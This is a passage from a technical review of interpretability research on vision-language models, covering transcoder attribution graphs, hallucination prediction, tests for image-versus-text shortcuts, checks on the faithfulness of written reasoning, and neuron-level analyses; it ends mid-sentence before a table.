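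They also applied the same perturbations to the original and rewritten models. The responses were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers, so the two models could diverge over many layers after an edit in the middle. Repeating the Mars edit in the original model would be a natural next step, since it only requires adding the same vectors to its hidden states.

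### What frozen attention leaves out

A graph can show what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to the position it came from. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text model correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature on the tokens after "(b)". It didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the correct year, because that happened in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

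This is a serious gap for questions about images, because visual information can only reach the answer position through attention. Suppose a model gives the colour of the wrong bottle. The graph may show that the colour came from the wrong patches, but not why the heads selected those patches, which is what we wanted to know. If no head copies "red" from a traffic light, the graph lacks an edge but doesn't show why. Some of the utilisation failures that VELens detects could be of this kind.

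Image tokens in Gemma 3 attend to one another in both directions, so the location of an active feature can be misleading, as it can in CLIP.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a way to explain attention patterns in language models through interactions between features, and to include these explanations in the graphs. This isn't yet a standard part of the method. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), a software library for building such graphs, still freezes attention and lists attention attribution as future work.

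### What one graph costs

Yang and colleagues give these costs, where an H100 is a data-centre processor for AI:

| Step | Cost | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Training the transcoders | About 60 hours on eight H100s | Each model |
| Computing the graph for a simple image question | 20 minutes on one H100 | Each answer |
| Finding what activates about 1,000 of its features | 20 H100 hours | Each answer, except for features already examined |
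| Naming and grouping the features | Manual work by experts | Each answer |

Interpreting the features takes 60 times as much computing as building the graph. Auditing 100 errors separately would take about 2,000 H100 hours, not including the time to group features, although reusing results for recurring features would reduce this. Interpretation takes so much computing partly because each image takes up 256 tokens in Gemma 3 but, in the worst case, provides no more information about a feature's meaning than one word of text.

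Visual features are also hard to name. Yang and colleagues use maps of the encoder's attention to estimate which part of each picture activated a feature, but they say these maps sometimes miss the relevant region. When they traced a picture of a sea otter, adding 30 more otter pictures to the examples made the features much easier to interpret. The improvement may be partly an illusion, because a feature for wet fur would look like an otter feature if most of the pictures it was tested on showed otters.

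The experts then merge features with similar functions into one node and add up their edges. Yang and colleagues often found many near-duplicate visual features active in the same graph. One cause is that every layer has its own transcoder, so a concept that persists through ten layers can appear ten times. As with VisualScratchpad's features, a test that removes only one copy may therefore miss the concept's effect.

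Cross-layer transcoders reduce the duplication by letting a feature contribute to the output of every later MLP layer as well as its own. Using ordinary transcoders on a text prompt about capitals, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. Merging makes the graph easier to read but can hide real steps. The ordinary graph showed the Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature and the two concepts then reinforcing each other over several layers, but the merged graph showed neither step.

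Cross-layer transcoders take more compute to train. Draye and colleagues needed 17 hours on eight H100s to train one for a text model with only 1 billion parameters.

### Transcoders and autoencoders under patch removal

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) tested whether transcoders identify the relevant parts of an image better than sparse autoencoders do. They trained both on every layer of Gemma-3-4B, with 40,960 features per layer. The two were almost equally accurate, leaving 4.9% and 4.8% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained.

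To rank image patches, they scored each feature at a patch by its activation multiplied by its effect on the logit *y* of the chosen word, then combined the scores over all features *i* and layers *l*:

S = Σ_{l,i} f_i^{(l)} (d_i^{(l)} · ∇y^{(l)})

where *f* is the activation, *d* is the vector that the feature writes, and ∇y is the gradient of the logit with respect to the MLP output. They then removed the ten top-ranked patches from photographs in the Flickr30K dataset and measured the effect on nouns and adjectives in the model's captions. In the published examples, removing the patches chosen with transcoders reduced the word's probability more and made the model less certain.

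Damianos and colleagues conclude that transcoder attributions have stronger and more stable effects. They show only individual pictures and report no average over the dataset, so we can't tell how often transcoders do better or by how much.

With the same gradients, both networks should also produce similar heat maps if the scores of all the features at a patch are simply added. The total then depends on the features only through the sum of *f_i d_i*. Apart from a constant, this sum is the reconstructed MLP output, and both networks reconstruct the same output about equally well. Any large difference between the maps would have to come from the reconstruction errors, the constants or another way of combining the scores. The better argument for transcoders is that they let researchers link features from layer to layer, which a heat map doesn't test.

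Damianos and colleagues also ran a control in which the image was irrelevant. They asked questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" or "What is the capital of France?" alongside unrelated photographs, ranked the patches for the answer, and removed the top-ranked ones. The answer's probability barely changed, and the graphs had very few connections between the image tokens and the answer.

The first result addresses one worry about deletion tests by showing that deleting patches doesn't automatically change an answer. But it can't validate the ranking, because deleting any patches would leave an answer unchanged if it didn't depend on the image. The model may also give the answer to an easy sum such a high probability that mild disruption has no measurable effect.

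The sparse graphs are more informative because a method that drew strong links from any picture to any answer would not have produced them. The transcoders passed this test in the examples shown. A harder test would use a picture that suggests a wrong answer, such as a road sign with the number 70 paired with the question about 20 + 30.

### Predicting hallucinations from the shape of a graph

If hallucinated answers come from a different kind of computation, their graphs might look different even to somebody who doesn't know what any feature means. Damianos and colleagues tested this on 150 of Gemma-3-4B's answers to HaloQuest, a benchmark for visual hallucinations. GPT-5 labelled 100 of the answers as hallucinated and 50 as correct. The researchers then calculated five measures from the graphs:

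| Average over the answers | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes on a path | 3.138 | 3.129 |
| Number of layers a path spans | 32.30 | 32.34 |
| Distance between a path's ends, in tokens | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Entropy of the feature activations | 3.748 | 3.705 |
| Share of the most active feature | 5.02% | 5.31% |

Entropy is −Σ p_i log p_i, where *p_i* is feature *i*'s share of the total activation. Entropy is higher when the activation is spread more evenly across features. The last three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). They suggest that hallucinated answers depend on slightly closer tokens and slightly fewer dominant features.

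A logistic regression on all five measures predicted which answers were hallucinated with a ROC-AUC of 0.68. The paper's chance classifier scored 0.55, although guessing should average 0.50. The 0.05 difference gives an idea of how much scores can vary with only 150 answers.

Statistical significance here means that the averages probably differ, but the individual answers in the two groups can still overlap almost completely. The average entropies, for example, differ by about 1%. Even the combined score, with an AUC of 0.68, separates the groups poorly. If each group's scores followed a bell curve of the same width, the centres would be only two thirds of a standard deviation apart, and the curves would share about three quarters of their area.

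The classifier's balanced accuracy was 0.60. This is the average of the share of hallucinated answers it flags and the share of correct answers it clears. Suppose both shares are 60%, and that 200 of a model's 1,000 answers are hallucinated (an invented rate). The classifier would flag 120 of the hallucinated answers and 320 of the 800 correct ones. Only 27% of the flagged answers would be hallucinated, compared with 20% of all answers, so a flag is weak evidence that an answer is hallucinated.

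The signal may not come from hallucination. The distance between tokens contributed most to the predictions, and it depends on the length of the question and answer. If hallucinated answers tended to be shorter, the classifier could be detecting length. Comparing it with a classifier given only the length would help rule this out. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a similar control. It predicts hallucinations from graphs of correlations between neurons, and these predictions beat those based on the wording of the question and answer in all three models tested. The paper presents this result as evidence that the graphs are informative, not as a competitive detector. Damianos and colleagues also don't claim to compete with detectors that use the model's output.

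Research on text models shows that graph structure can predict errors much better when the task is very uniform. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) built a graph for each step of Llama-3.1-8B's written reasoning and trained a classifier to recognise the incorrect steps.

| Task | AUC from graph structure | Best alternative |
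|---|---|---|
| Synthetic arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Synthetic true/false logic | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| School maths problems in words (GSM8K) | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The alternatives used the model's output probabilities or its hidden states, and the HaloQuest experiment didn't include such a comparison. But even on arithmetic, catching 95% of the incorrect steps meant wrongly flagging 37% of the correct ones, and on the word problems the figure was 80%. Zhao and colleagues also found that the signs of an error differed greatly from task to task. HaloQuest's varied questions are probably more like the word problems than the arithmetic, so an AUC of 0.68 isn't surprising.

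Besides making predictions, they used the analysis to choose individual transcoder features to change, which corrected some of the faulty reasoning. We would learn more about the causes of hallucinations from a similar experiment than from a slightly higher AUC.

### Would different transcoders give the same graph?

The studies by Yang and colleagues and by Damianos and colleagues both used Gemma-3-4B, so it is still unknown how well the results carry over to larger models or other designs. Yang and colleagues suspect that Gemma's vision encoder and two-way attention made tracing harder. The graphs could also depend on the particular transcoders used, which would be a problem even when tracing a single answer from this model.

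Damianos and colleagues checked how specific their features were by counting the distinct tokens that activated each one. Only 4 of the 40,960 features were active for a single token, about half were active for 21 to 100, and 45 were active for all 2,413 tokens in the sample. This test is strict, since a good "dog" feature should also respond to "puppy". But a feature active for every token can hardly stand for one concept, so any label on its node would be misleading.

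Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They examined 13 openly available sets of transcoders, including some for Gemma 3 4B, and found that many features were close copies of single MLP neurons. In late layers, these copies accounted for more than half of all feature activity. They also reappeared in transcoders retrained from a different random start.

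The other features varied more between training runs. Their slopes (how much the output changes when the input changes slightly) also poorly matched those of the original MLP layer. Edges in the graph are calculated from such slopes, so they may misrepresent the original model even if the transcoder reproduces the layer's output accurately. The copies of neurons are scarce in early layers, where a path from the image begins. Shabalin and Piotrowski used text, so visual features may behave differently.

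One could train a second set of transcoders and check whether the path from the six-fingered hand to "five" appears again. Shabalin and Piotrowski built useful graphs for text prompts directly from MLP neurons, without transcoders. If the path also appeared in such a graph, it would be much harder to dismiss as a product of the transcoders' training.

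## Did the model reason from the image or take a shortcut?

One question in *Chimera*, a test suite built from Wikipedia diagrams, is which colour represents the television channel ITV4 in a graph. The options are yellow-green, dark red, teal and purple. The researchers gave a 90-billion-parameter Llama model this question with a blank picture, and it chose teal, the correct answer. Its written reasoning was that the key to the graph was missing and that the channel would probably have a colour distinct from the others.

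A benchmark would score that answer as a success, and people rarely investigate successes. But a correct answer can hide a fault that will cause errors later. If the model picked teal because of how the options were worded, it will also pick teal for a graph in which ITV4 is purple. A single correct answer can also be luck, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Auditing a correct answer therefore means checking whether the model would have answered differently if the image had shown different evidence.

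### Three shortcuts in reading diagrams

The researchers tested 15 open models with about 3 to 90 billion parameters on 1,500 diagrams. The multiple-choice questions ask a model to recognise an element, understand a relation, connect the diagram to background knowledge or draw a conclusion. The researchers also reduced every diagram to a list of short facts, which they gave to the models either as a simplified drawing or as sentences. Average accuracy was:

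| Input | Recognition | Relations | Background knowledge | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original diagram | 80.6% | 85.8% | 87.7% | 85.7% |
| Facts as a simplified drawing | 76.1% | 84.2% | 88.0% | 84.6% |
| Facts as sentences | 89.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 90.1% |

Visual memorisation means recalling a picture from training instead of reading it. A model that reads diagrams should find the simplified drawings easier, but the models did about 2 percentage points better on the originals. *Chimera* attributes this to the models relying slightly on memorised images. However, most of the difference comes from the recognition questions, and the models may find the simplified drawings hard to read. Missing facts are a less likely explanation, because the sentences contain the same facts and gave the best results. New diagrams in the original style, published after the models' training, would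 be a more direct test.

Knowledge recall means answering from facts learned in training. The other tasks build on recognition, so it should be the easiest, but its accuracy was the lowest by about 5 points. The researchers infer that background knowledge helps with the other three. This comparison is weaker evidence because the questions differ between tasks, and finding the right colour in a crowded key may be hard. Recognition also scored lowest when the models were given sentences instead of an image. The paper describes larger models as less susceptible to this shortcut in one place and more susceptible in another.

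The third kind, the Clever Hans shortcut, relies on cues in the wording. To isolate it, the researchers repeated the recognition questions with a blank image, because background knowledge should help least on those questions. They estimated the effect at about 15%, even though they had already tried to discard every question that a model could answer without the image. The largest Qwen model did worse without the image than the smallest.

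The blank-image test is the best controlled of the three comparisons because it changes only the image. The three percentages have different baselines, so the paper's ranking of the shortcuts as slight, moderate and significant is only rough.

### Removing the image from one question

Suppose a traffic light is green and a model correctly answers "green". We can ask again with a blank image, and once more with the lamp recoloured red. There are four possible patterns:

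| Answer with a blank image | Answer with a red lamp | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Green" | "Green" | The wording is enough, and the lamp's colour has no influence |
| "Green" | "Red" | The wording is enough, but the lamp's colour overrides it |
| Something else | "Red" | The answer depends on the lamp's colour |
| Something else | "Green" | The answer depends on something else in the image |

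The first two patterns look the same if we test only the blank image, but in the second the model is using the lamp as it should. Blank-image accuracy on a benchmark therefore measures how many questions a shortcut could answer, which may be more than it did answer when the model had the image. The last pattern may be a shortcut within the image, such as answering "green" whenever there is a traffic light. An answer that stays the same however the image changes is also fine when the question doesn't require an image, as with the sums that Damianos and colleagues paired with unrelated photographs.

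Removing only part of an image gives results that are harder to interpret. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) hid random blocks of the images in four benchmarks. They report that five models lost only a little accuracy, even with three quarters of the image hidden. They conclude that the models often rely on the text, but the remaining quarter may sometimes have been enough to answer the question. EAGLE's measure of reliance on language priors handles partial evidence better, because it tracks a word's probability as image regions are restored one by one.

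Removing an input entirely also risks giving the model something unlike its training data. To avoid this, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, kept the text, images or video, and audio in 273 questions but damaged them, for example by deleting words, adding visual noise or muting part of the sound. They tested 14 models, six of them from Google's Gemini family, that had scored 64–84% on the undamaged questions.

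At the highest level of damage, deleting words lowered accuracy by 10–14 points and adding visual noise lowered it by 3–16 points, while reducing image resolution had little effect. The questions also became harder for people, so Kang and colleagues kept only cases in which the original answer was still defensible, then subtracted the drop in human accuracy. The models still lost 5.5–10.9 points more than people did in the five conditions compared.

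One result suggests that deleting the text can underestimate how much a model relies on it. When the visual noise was heavy, all 14 models did worse with slightly damaged text than with badly damaged text (63.0% versus 65.9% accuracy for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus). Deleting the text would not reveal this effect. The models may keep trusting text that looks nearly intact, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

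The study also defines two measures that use removal:

shortcut gap = accuracy with text only − accuracy of random guessing

misleading effect = accuracy without an input − accuracy with that input damaged

The shortcut gap directly measures how well a model can do with the text alone. A drop in performance after damaging an input is more ambiguous, because a model that combines all its inputs properly will also do worse.

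### One image standing in for several

Testing a model with blank images doesn't reveal every shortcut. When asked how two photographs differ, a model may use only one of them and guess. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this the single-image shortcut. Among the 32,688 questions it examined from 19 public benchmarks, 21.2% could be answered from one image and another 3.0% without any image.

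To test whether models take this shortcut, they turned the hidden images grey and kept the prompt and the number, order and size of the images unchanged. They then calculated how much of the benefit of all the images a single image provides:

ρ = (Acc_one − Acc_text) / (Acc_all − Acc_text)

Here Acc_text is the accuracy with all images hidden, Acc_one is the accuracy with one image visible (averaged over the choice of image), and Acc_all is the accuracy with all images visible. If these were 30%, 60% and 70%, the ratio would be 30/40, or 0.75.

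Across 23 open models, the median ratio was 0.78 on questions that the audit had removed because they needed only one image or none, and 0.18 on those it had kept. The high ratio is mainly evidence that the audit sorted the questions well, since it had selected them for this property. When the researchers replaced the hidden images with ones from other questions instead of grey rectangles, the ratios were 0.65 and 0.14, so the difference isn't specific to grey rectangles.

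We can learn more about what the models do from their wrong answers. For each question that needs several images, Cho and colleagues collected the answers a model gave when shown each image alone, then checked whether its wrong answer with all the images matched any of these.

| Model | Wrong answers that match | Expected if the wrong option were random |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.6% | 46.2% |
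| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 81.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.4% | 48.8% |

Some of these matches come from the wording, which can lead the model to choose an option whatever the images show. When the researchers left out the answers that the model also gave with no image, the match rates fell to 66–69%, compared with 46–52% expected by chance. The remaining difference is good evidence that single images influence many errors, but it doesn't establish that the model ignored the other images. A detail in one photograph could lead the model to the same option even if it compared all of them.

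The procedure also works for a single answer. With four images, it takes six runs: one with no images, one with all of them and one with each image alone. If the second image is the only one that produces the model's final answer when shown alone, the natural next step is to change the evidence in another image and see whether the answer changes.

For longer answers, one can compare each word's probability when the model is given all the images with its probability when the model is given only the image that makes that word most likely. Cho and colleagues use this comparison in training to give more credit to words that are more likely given all the images than given any single one. This training raised three open models' scores by 2.6–6.0 points on questions that need several images.

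### Dividing one prediction between image and text

*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), which estimates how much the image and the text each contributed to a single prediction. CMA also looks for a realistic edit that changes the prediction. It is designed for multimodal classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels.

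CMA first searches for a version of the image and text that is close to the original but that the classifier labels differently. Two diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, produce candidate edits, and the classifier's scores guide the search. CMA accepts an edit only if the new label stays the same across several slight random reconstructions of the image.

The method then mixes the original inputs with the edited ones. For each mixture, it calculates the log-odds of the originally predicted label, whose probability is *p*:

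v = log [p / (1 − p)]

Let v(I,T) be the score with the original image and text, v(I) the score with only the image original, v(T) the score with only the text original, and v(∅) the score with both edited. The contributions are

Φ_I = v(I) − v(∅)

Φ_T = v(T) − v(∅)

Φ_IT = v(I,T) − v(I) − v(T) + v(∅)

Φ_IT is the interaction, the part of the score difference that neither input explains on its own. Suppose the four scores are 3.0, 2.0, −1.5 and −2.0 (invented numbers). Restoring only the image adds 4.0, restoring only the text adds 0.5, and the interaction adds another 0.5. These sum to 5.0, the whole difference in score between the original and the edited inputs, so their shares are 80%, 10% and 10%.

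The image may contain the best evidence, so a large share of the attribution for the image isn't suspicious in itself. CMA therefore compares the three contributions with those of other inputs to the same classifier and flags unusual combinations. A person can then inspect the edit that changed the prediction. In one example, a classifier diagnosed a collapsed lung from an X-ray although the accompanying report ruled it out. The image received 86.8% of the attribution, and removing a feature related to a medical tube changed the diagnosis.

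Hasić and colleagues tested CMA on classifiers built from Gemma-3-4B. They trained one to depend on images and another to depend on text, and CMA identified the correct input for all 100 test cases of each. It also detected shortcuts that they had planted in the training data:

| Planted shortcut | Cases flagged | Average share of the cue's own input, without → with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Small marker in the corner of a picture of a digit | 100% | Image: 39.6% → 74.9% |
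| Line of text naming a site | 73.8% | Text: 41.2% → 72.9% |
| Hospital mark on an X-ray | 100% | Image: 18.8% → 77.7% |

None of the shortcut-free inputs triggered a flag at the same threshold. The test groups were small, with at most 15 inputs each. InterSHAP, an older method, detected the shortcuts almost as well, so CMA's main advantage is that its edits show where the cue is. The edited regions closely matched both image markers, with overlap scores of 0.97 and 0.84 out of 1.

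These conditions were favourable because the planted cues appeared in only 2–6% of the training data. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that CMA may not flag a shortcut the model takes on most inputs, because the shortcut then looks typical. Models could easily rely on the wording of questions that often. The edits can still be informative in such cases, but someone has to choose which answers to examine.

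### Adapting CMA to a model that writes text

The simplest adaptation is to keep a fixed list of answers. Hasić and colleagues gave Qwen3.8 Omni Flash 47 dermatology cases with five options each through a commercial interface, and used the probabilities of its first answer token. The text's average share rose from 29.8% for the shortest case descriptions to 52.7% for the longest, while the image's share fell from 41.8% to 16.1%. This shift is plausible, and the result shows that CMA can run on such a model, but its accuracy there is untested because nobody knows the true shares.

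A free-form answer has no fixed list of alternatives. "Green", "a green light" and "it means go" may express the same answer in different tokens, so the score would need to cover a set of equivalent phrases or compare two chosen answers, such as "green" and "red". The search for edits would also need a way to check whether the answer's meaning changed. Otherwise, an edit that only made the model rephrase its answer would count as a success.

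Testing whether an answer depends on the image is harder when the model writes out its reasoning, because the image can influence the answer through earlier words such as "the lamp is green". Keeping those words fixed while editing the image would hide that influence. Letting the model write new reasoning for each edit measures the image's total effect, but requires several runs because sampled reasoning varies. Comparing the results of both methods could show how much of the image's influence passes through the written words.

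To test the model's use of evidence, edits to the text also need to be limited to details such as the description of a patient, because changing the question may change the correct answer. The comparison group would also need similar questions, because an arithmetic question and a question about colour shouldn't depend on the image equally. Each input already takes 45–71 seconds on one graphics processor.

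### Checking written reasoning against the picture

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, but reading it may not reveal a shortcut, because the text may only justify an answer that something else has already settled. *SPD-Faith Bench* tests for this with 3,000 pairs of photographs. In each pair, the researchers edited one photograph by recolouring, moving or removing objects, and human annotators checked the result. Two thirds of the pairs have one difference, and the rest have two to five.

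For pairs with one difference, Lv and colleagues asked separately whether the pictures were the same and whether they were different. A model that answers "yes" to both contradicts itself. For pairs with several differences, they asked how many there were, then told the model that its own number was correct and asked it to find them. GPT-4o judged whether each described difference was real. If a model makes *n* claims, its score for "reasoning faithfulness" is

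DRF = (number of claims that match a real difference) / n

The table shows four of the 12 models tested:

| Model | Contradictions, easy pairs | Contradictions, hard pairs | Difference sensitivity | DRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 22.8% | 82.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude-4.5-Haiku | 16.5% | 37.5% | 64.5% | 38.2% |
| GLM-4.5V | 8.0% | 19.5% | 92.5% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.0% | 12.2% | 42.8% | 29.5% |

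Qwen contradicted itself less often on hard pairs than on easy ones because it missed more of the differences. It described the pictures as the same for 90.1% of hard pairs, compared with 76.0% of easy ones. The proprietary models contradicted themselves more often as the differences became harder to see, which Lv and colleagues attribute to a tendency to agree with the question.

The main text describes difference sensitivity as the rate at which a model detects that anything has changed, but the appendix defines it by how close the model's count is to the true number. Under the appendix's formula, sensitivity could never be lower than the share of exactly correct counts, yet the reported sensitivity is lower for five of the models. The main text's definition therefore fits the reported values better.

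Lv and colleagues describe the gap between sensitivity and DRF as "seeing but lying". A simpler explanation is that noticing a change is easier than describing it. The follow-up prompt also encourages invention because it repeats the model's count as fact. A model that wrongly counted four differences may make up the missing ones to match that number.

DRF compares the model's words with the picture, not with the model's computation. A true description would therefore score one even if the model never used it to reach its answer, while an accurate report of what the model misperceived would score zero. To test whether the answer depends on the reasoning, one could change a sentence in the reasoning, such as "the bus turned blue", and see whether the final answer changes to match.

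The researchers compared attention maps with Token Activation Maps and described two types of failure. In perceptual blindness, little attention falls on the changed region. In perception-reasoning dissociation, attention reaches the region but the model describes it wrongly. They treat the second pattern as proof that the model saw the change, but a probe for the changed attribute would be better evidence than an attention map.

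Attention to the image also declined as the reasoning grew longer. Some decline is expected, because attention weights sum to one and each new word tends to reduce the image's share. The decline would be more worrying if restoring attention to the image at a late step corrected the answer.

In a further experiment that added hints to the prompts, an "implicit" hint raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MathVision, a set of visual maths problems, by 49.7 points. The paper describes this hint as a change of format that adds no information, but it is hard to believe that formatting alone produced such a large gain. In its case studies, hints supply a target answer and the model then invents measurements to justify it. If the main experiment used similar hints, it shows that models will rationalise an answer they have been given. That is a different failure of written reasoning from relying on the question's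 wording.

### More active neurons in unfaithful answers

Lv and colleagues also counted the neurons that were active while a model wrote its response. In the MLP layers of these models, each neuron has a gate that controls how much signal passes through it. For neuron *i* in layer *l*, with gate weights *w* and hidden state *h* at token *t*, they defined

a_{l,i} = 1 if Σ_t SiLU(w_{l,i} · h_{l,t}) > 0, and 0 otherwise

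The sum covers the tokens of the response. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into small negative ones. The share of active neurons among the *N* in the layer is

R_l = (1/N) Σ_i a_{l,i}

and the neuron activation difference ratio is

ΔR_l = (average R_l over unfaithful responses) − (average R_l over faithful responses)

If 42% of a layer's neurons are active in unfaithful responses and 35% in faithful ones (invented numbers), the difference is 0.07. On *SPD-Faith Bench*, the differences were mostly below 0.1. On a separate set of more complex reasoning tasks, where GPT-4o labelled responses as faithful or unfaithful, the differences reached 0.22 in the middle and deep layers. The paper interprets this as a fundamental shift in how the model works when complex reasoning fails.

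The ratio shows only that activity and faithfulness vary together. A difficult picture could cause both the extra activity and the mistake. The mistake could also cause the extra activity, because a model that invents a difference writes different words, which activate different neurons. Response length may matter too. SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so one strong activation can outweigh low values on many tokens, and a longer response gives each neuron more chances to have one. Comparing responses of the same length to equally difficult pictures would rule out some of these explanations.

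The ratio also counts neurons without identifying them. Two responses could activate entirely different neurons and still have the same *R*, so a difference of zero wouldn't mean the computation was the same. We also can't tell from a difference of 0.22 which neurons to change.

A causal test would first find neurons that are more active in unfaithful responses, then silence them while the model describes new pictures and check whether the descriptions improve. As a control, it would silence equally active random neurons from the same layers. Lv and colleagues report no such test. The closest is one stage of their correction method, which reduces an MLP layer's output by 10% when its update diverges from that of the attention heads. Together with a boost to visual attention, this raised a measure of consistency between Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses from 38.2% to 40.3%. But this stage weakens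 every neuron in the layer, so the small gain doesn't show whether the unusually active ones caused the unfaithful responses.

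## Are there neurons that cause hallucination?

Lv and colleagues counted active neurons without identifying any, and the "neurons" that Lyu and colleagues steered are autoencoder features of the vision encoder. Neither of these earlier results shows whether particular neurons in the language model cause hallucination. To find out, we first need to measure what one neuron contributes to one word.

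### What one neuron adds to a word

Each neuron *i* in an MLP layer has an activation *a_i*, which depends on the input, and a fixed vector of output weights *d_i*. The neuron adds *a_i d_i* to the hidden state. If *W_v* is the row of the output matrix for token *v*, the neuron's contribution to that token's logit is

c_i(v) = a_i (W_v · d_i)

Suppose a model calls a red traffic light "green", and three neurons have these invented values at the position where it writes the answer:

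| Neuron | Activation | Effect on "green" per unit | Effect on "red" per unit | Contribution to "green" minus "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| B | 8 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.6 |

Neuron B is the most active, but it raises both words equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The three neurons together favour "green" by 0.3. Without neuron A, they would favour "red" by 0.6, which would change the answer if the rest of the model favoured neither word.

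Like Yu and Ananiadou's score for what attention heads copy, this score ignores what later layers do with the contribution. In *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use it as a baseline, along with the gradient of the logit with respect to the neuron's activation. The gradient accounts for later layers, but only for very small changes in the activation.

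Even if switching off neuron A corrected the answer, A would not necessarily be a hallucination neuron. It might make the model more likely to answer "green" whenever there is a traffic light, including when the light is green. A neuron that causes hallucination in general would have to push the model towards unsupported answers across many pictures and words.

### Automatic descriptions of neurons

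The next step is usually to find out what the neuron responds to. The language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 352,256 MLP neurons, too many for people to inspect, so Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, used GPT-4o to describe them. For each neuron, they found the 50 image–caption pairs, out of 23,000, that activated it most. They gave GPT-4o five of the top 20, with the image patches shaded according to the neuron's activation, and it wrote a one-sentence description.

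To test a description, they used it to predict the neuron's activations on other pairs from the top 20. A segmentation model marked the image regions that matched the description, and GPT-4o predicted the activations on the caption's words. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Xu and colleagues calculated it for 800 neurons of each type, choosing neurons whose type was clear:

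| Neurons that respond to | Description from top examples | Description from random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Image tokens | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| Text tokens | 0.240 | 0.149 |
| Both | 0.235 | 0.175 |

A correlation of 0.16 means the predictions account for less than 3% of the variation in a neuron's activations. For image neurons, showing GPT-4o the pictures that activated the neuron most was hardly better than showing it random ones. The results for InternVL-2.5-8B were slightly lower. The neurons pictured in the paper score between 0.31 and 0.91, so they aren't typical.

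The poor match between descriptions and activations is partly due to the test. The segmentation model marks each patch as matching or not, so it can't reproduce graded activations, and it may find nothing for a description such as "people interacting with objects". Many neurons are also polysemantic (one responds to both doughnuts and carrots), so no short description would fit them. Whatever the reason, a label such as "traffic lights" on neuron A would be weak evidence about its role in the wrong answer.

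Dismissing neurons that have no obvious function is also risky. Xu and colleagues removed the neurons that were barely active even on their top examples, which made up 14.6% of all neurons. Accuracy on questions about images fell from 65.6% to 58.9%. Removing the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%, so the barely active neurons matter less than average but still contribute to accuracy.

### Groups of neurons for a concept

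Wang and colleagues started from a concept and looked for the neurons that depend on it. They generated pictures of each of 80 concepts, such as a dog or a fire hydrant. Inside the vision encoder, they replaced the patches showing the concept with noise. The model captioned each picture with and without the noise. For each picture, they selected the 100 neurons whose average activation fell most when the concept was hidden.

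Each neuron then received a membership score between 0 and 1 for the concept. The score was higher if the neuron was among the top 100 for many pictures and if its activation fell a lot. Dropping the lowest scores left an average of 601 neurons per concept in LLaVA-NeXT-7B (0.17% of the total) and 847 in Janus-Pro-7B (0.26%).

Hiding the dog also changed the caption, from "a dog swimming in the water" to "water with ripples". A neuron could therefore belong to the "dog" group because it is active when the model writes "dog", rather than because it carries visual information about dogs. Comparing activations over the same fixed caption in both conditions would separate these possibilities.

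To improve visual question answering, Wang and colleagues amplified the neurons for the concepts in the picture, and similar groups for question words such as "where", in proportion to their membership scores. When LLaVA-NeXT was asked what the cars at a traffic light should do, this changed its answer from "stop" to "go", which was correct. The average effect was tiny:

| Model | Accuracy on COCO-QA | Accuracy on VQA-v2 |
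|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 64.51% → 64.74% | 58.85% → 59.06% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.01% → 55.12% | 51.80% → 51.98% |

Switching the same neurons off had a much larger effect than amplifying them. It cut LLaVA-NeXT's performance on COCO-QA by around 10%, while switching off as many random neurons had almost no effect. So these neurons are important for answering the questions, but too little activity in them doesn't seem to cause most errors. If it did, amplifying them should have corrected many more.

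### H-Neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim about hallucination neurons in *H-Neurons*. They report that a tiny set of neurons predicts whether a language model's answer to a text-only question is hallucinated. Hallucination here means a false factual answer, since there is no image to contradict.

They asked each model general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. At the tokens containing the answer, they measured each neuron's share of its layer's output:

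share_i = ‖a_i d_i‖ / ‖Σ_j a_j d_j‖

This share measures only size, whereas the contribution to a logit also has a direction. A neuron that pushes strongly towards the correct word therefore gets the same share as one that pushes equally strongly towards a wrong word.

A logistic regression then predicted from these shares whether an answer was hallucinated. Its training included an L1 penalty, which charges for the total size of the weights and drives most of them to zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons. Gao and colleagues tested the classifiers on equal numbers of true and hallucinated answers, so guessing would score 50%. Each cell below gives the accuracy with random neurons, then with the selected ones:

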